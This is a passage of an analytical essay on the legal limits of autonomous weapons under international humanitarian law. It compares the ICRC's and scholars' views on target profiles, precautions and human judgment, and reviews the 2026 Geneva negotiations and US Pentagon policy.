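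Wood seems right that the law shouldn't push a commander toward the barrage. But the ICRC has a good answer. It says that choosing an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a drone operator could watch the area and pick out the tanks, the commander should compare the munition with that drone as well as with the barrage.

### The command center and the road

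Wood's most ambitious example involves an enemy command center with five to ten civilians inside. Attackers can bomb the building, killing everyone in it, or send in a small autonomous drone that recognizes uniforms and weapons. The drone may mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and Wood assumes that it will kill three to five civilians. Because the bomb would kill more, Wood argues that using the drone must be lawful if bombing the building is, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal.

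One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense. The drone executes a process, and the person who launched it directed it at the command center. On this view, the janitor with the mop is an incidental casualty in both cases.

Even if this works for the building, it doesn't apply to a road. The command center is a military objective, and the civilians are in danger because they are inside it. In a district with 1,000 pickups, each truck is a separate object, and 980 of them have no part in the fighting. A commander who sent a weapon to attack that model of truck couldn't call the 980 bystanders to an attack on something else. Additional Protocol I also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or similar area as a single one.

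Wood doesn't argue for such an attack. When fighters and civilians look alike, Wood says, distinction often requires forces to hold their fire until someone acts violently or otherwise takes a direct part in hostilities. Software might recognize a person aiming a rifle, but Wood concedes that it may not recognize someone carrying supplies to a combat unit. A careful program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise. The plain pickup is therefore safe from an autonomous weapon under both Wood's approach and the ICRC's, at least while nobody is shooting from it.

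Both sides also hold the people who deploy the weapon responsible and expect them to know what could trigger it. They disagree about cases like the excavator, where a weapon usually finds military equipment but sometimes attacks a civilian object. They also disagree about autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC would ban and Wood would sometimes allow.

In a note about the civilian vans and cars that Russian and Ukrainian forces use, Wood says that armies must mark vehicles they use regularly and cites Article 44(3) of Additional Protocol I, but the duty in that article applies to people, not vehicles. Wood adds that even marked vehicles of this kind can make identification harder for both people and machines.

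### Do the precautions require human judgment?

The ICRC's argument depends on a person making the legal judgment, which is why that judgment has to be settled when the weapon is activated. If a machine could lawfully make it at the moment of the strike, a change in the target's status after activation would not cause a legal problem.

*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), by Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, examines Article 57, which sets out the duty to verify targets and take other precautions. Jensen argues that the article requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. If machines can eventually do the analysis as well as people or better, he thinks the law shouldn't prevent them from doing so. He would hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the rules, rather than the best humanly possible.

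The wording of Article 57 is a difficulty for this view, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean people. Jensen replies that the phrase covers every level of command, including the officers who send an autonomous weapon into battle. In the negotiations of the 1970s, Switzerland and several other delegations worried that the phrase would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. The delegates were arguing about rank, so their debate is little evidence of whether a machine could do part of the work.

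Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets. Britain thinks that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable, and prefers safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use. In 2019 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He regarded human control as a possible means of following the law.

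Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on government proposals and a workshop of 27 legal experts held by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. They found wide agreement that people may rely on machines for some of the work of complying with international humanitarian law, but only up to a limit. The experts gave several reasons for a limit, including that machines can't be held accountable and that some judgments depend on context that technical indicators can't capture, but they didn't agree on where the limit lies.

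They also disagreed about whether a "specific military objective" can be a class of targets or has to be one particular target when a weapon works from a target profile. The first reading is easier to apply to tanks than to pickups. Software may be able to recognize "enemy tanks in this valley", but not "pickups carrying fighters", because the sensor detects only the pickups.

Even if Jensen is right about the law, neither a machine nor a person could do the analysis from a picture of a pickup's roof. A future weapon with access to patrol reports and intercepted calls might do it well. The case for having people decide about pickups is therefore mostly practical, because today it is usually people who can get such information.

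### Four hard cases

The ICRC's restriction works best for objects that are built for war, remain lawful targets, and look unlike anything the law protects, but some vehicles meet only part of that description.

| | Military by nature? | Likely to remain a lawful target? | Looks different from protected vehicles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Army truck of a civilian model** | Arguable | Usually, while the army keeps it | No |
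| **Pickup with a mounted gun** | Arguable | Usually, until someone removes the gun | Mostly |
| **Captured tank** | Yes | Depends on what its captors do with it | Not from a tank on display |
| **Military ambulance** | Not in the relevant sense | Normally not a lawful target at all | Often not |

Suppose an army buys 500 ordinary pickups and keeps them for years. They could count as military by nature because they are permanent army equipment, or not count because the manufacturer built them for any buyer. The ICRC's examples of typical military vehicles, such as tanks and armored personnel carriers, don't settle which reading is right. On the first reading, a designer could add the model to a target profile and claim to be targeting only the army's trucks, although the weapon would also attack identical civilian trucks. The ICRC's separate test for foreseeable civilian triggers would forbid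 this wherever civilians drive that model, but a treaty that only limited targets to objects that are "military by nature" might not.

A pickup with a machine gun bolted to its bed began as a civilian vehicle but now works as a weapon. Its status is fairly stable and the gun can make it recognizable from above, so there is a reasonable case for allowing autonomous weapons to target it where nothing else looks similar. But in our district, about one civilian truck also seemed to carry a gun, which left a 9% chance of error. In some countries, police or guards also mount guns on trucks without taking part in the war. A treaty that allowed such targets would have to define them carefully, because a vague exception could easily grow to cover pickups in general.

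A captured tank, or one rusting in a field, is military by nature, but destroying it may offer no military advantage. Ukraine has displayed wrecked Russian tanks in central Kyiv, where families come to look at them. A weapon that recognized the model perfectly could attack one in the middle of a crowd. If a captured tank is back in service, the weapon might attack a crew from its own side, or fail to attack a lawful target in enemy hands because the model isn't on its list.

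The military ambulance is the most troubling case. Like the British medics' vehicle, it may share its design with a vehicle that is a lawful target, so both would fit the same target profile. Bruun and colleagues note that attackers must verify both that a target is military and that it isn't under special protection. Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians doesn't solve this, because ambulances collect the wounded at the front, where there may be no civilians nearby. A weapon could therefore attack an ambulance while complying with the ICRC's limits on both target type and area. Protecting the ambulance would require a marking that the weapon can detect, or a person who checks the target before the strike.

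A more direct rule might avoid these problems by allowing a target profile only if no protected object expected in the area matches it. This would cover the army's pickups and the ambulance. But nobody could tell from the weapon alone whether its use was legal, because that would depend on who was driving through the valley. An inspector can check much more easily whether a profile includes pickups, although a later software update could change the profile. It makes sense to have both rules, as the ICRC in effect proposes.

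Under this restriction, autonomous weapons could miss many military targets. In the earlier example of an army that switched to civilian models, a profile limited to armor found only 18 of 100 military vehicles. However, the ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. Forces could therefore still use the drones that follow a van that a person has marked, even after the radio link is lost, but not weapons that find vans by themselves.

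### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has led the talks since 2017. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets autonomous weapons can engage, but didn't say which. That year the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called for binding rules by 2026.

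Countries will miss the deadline for agreeing on legal rules for autonomous weapons. The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, where decisions required consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, both phrases had been removed, and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

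The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters here because a limit on target types is a restriction. The new mandate doesn't rule out such a limit, but any member can block it. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, as does Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's account of the final hours is mostly about Russian objections, but Løvold also says that the two countries had been weakening the text for days and had done the same to an expert report in September.

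The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The ICRC notes that this resolution and one from 2023 affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. But Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and the 2024 resolution led to further talks rather than a limit on targets.

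Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with landmines. The convention's members restricted mines in 1996, but most states thought the restrictions too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims, but says mines haven't been completely eliminated because major military powers are reluctant to give them up. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would have the same weakness, since it wouldn't bind two of the countries most likely to use such weapons.

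### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't confine autonomous weapons to objects built for war. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security reports that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

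A weapon sent to find any armored vehicle, or any pickup, would probably have too broad a target to count as semi-autonomous and would instead be classed as autonomous. The directive allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions, but IHL would still apply.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports that the country has used one. The Pentagon hasn't said so directly. It may be keeping more human control over some weapons than their technology requires. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack.

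That caution may not last. In June, Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The deadline for updating the directive passed in early September, apparently without a new version. In October, Defense Secretary Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

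Some members of Congress want firmer limits. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Such a provision would address who is responsible for an attack, not what a weapon may search for, so an officer with full authority could still approve a target profile that includes pickups.
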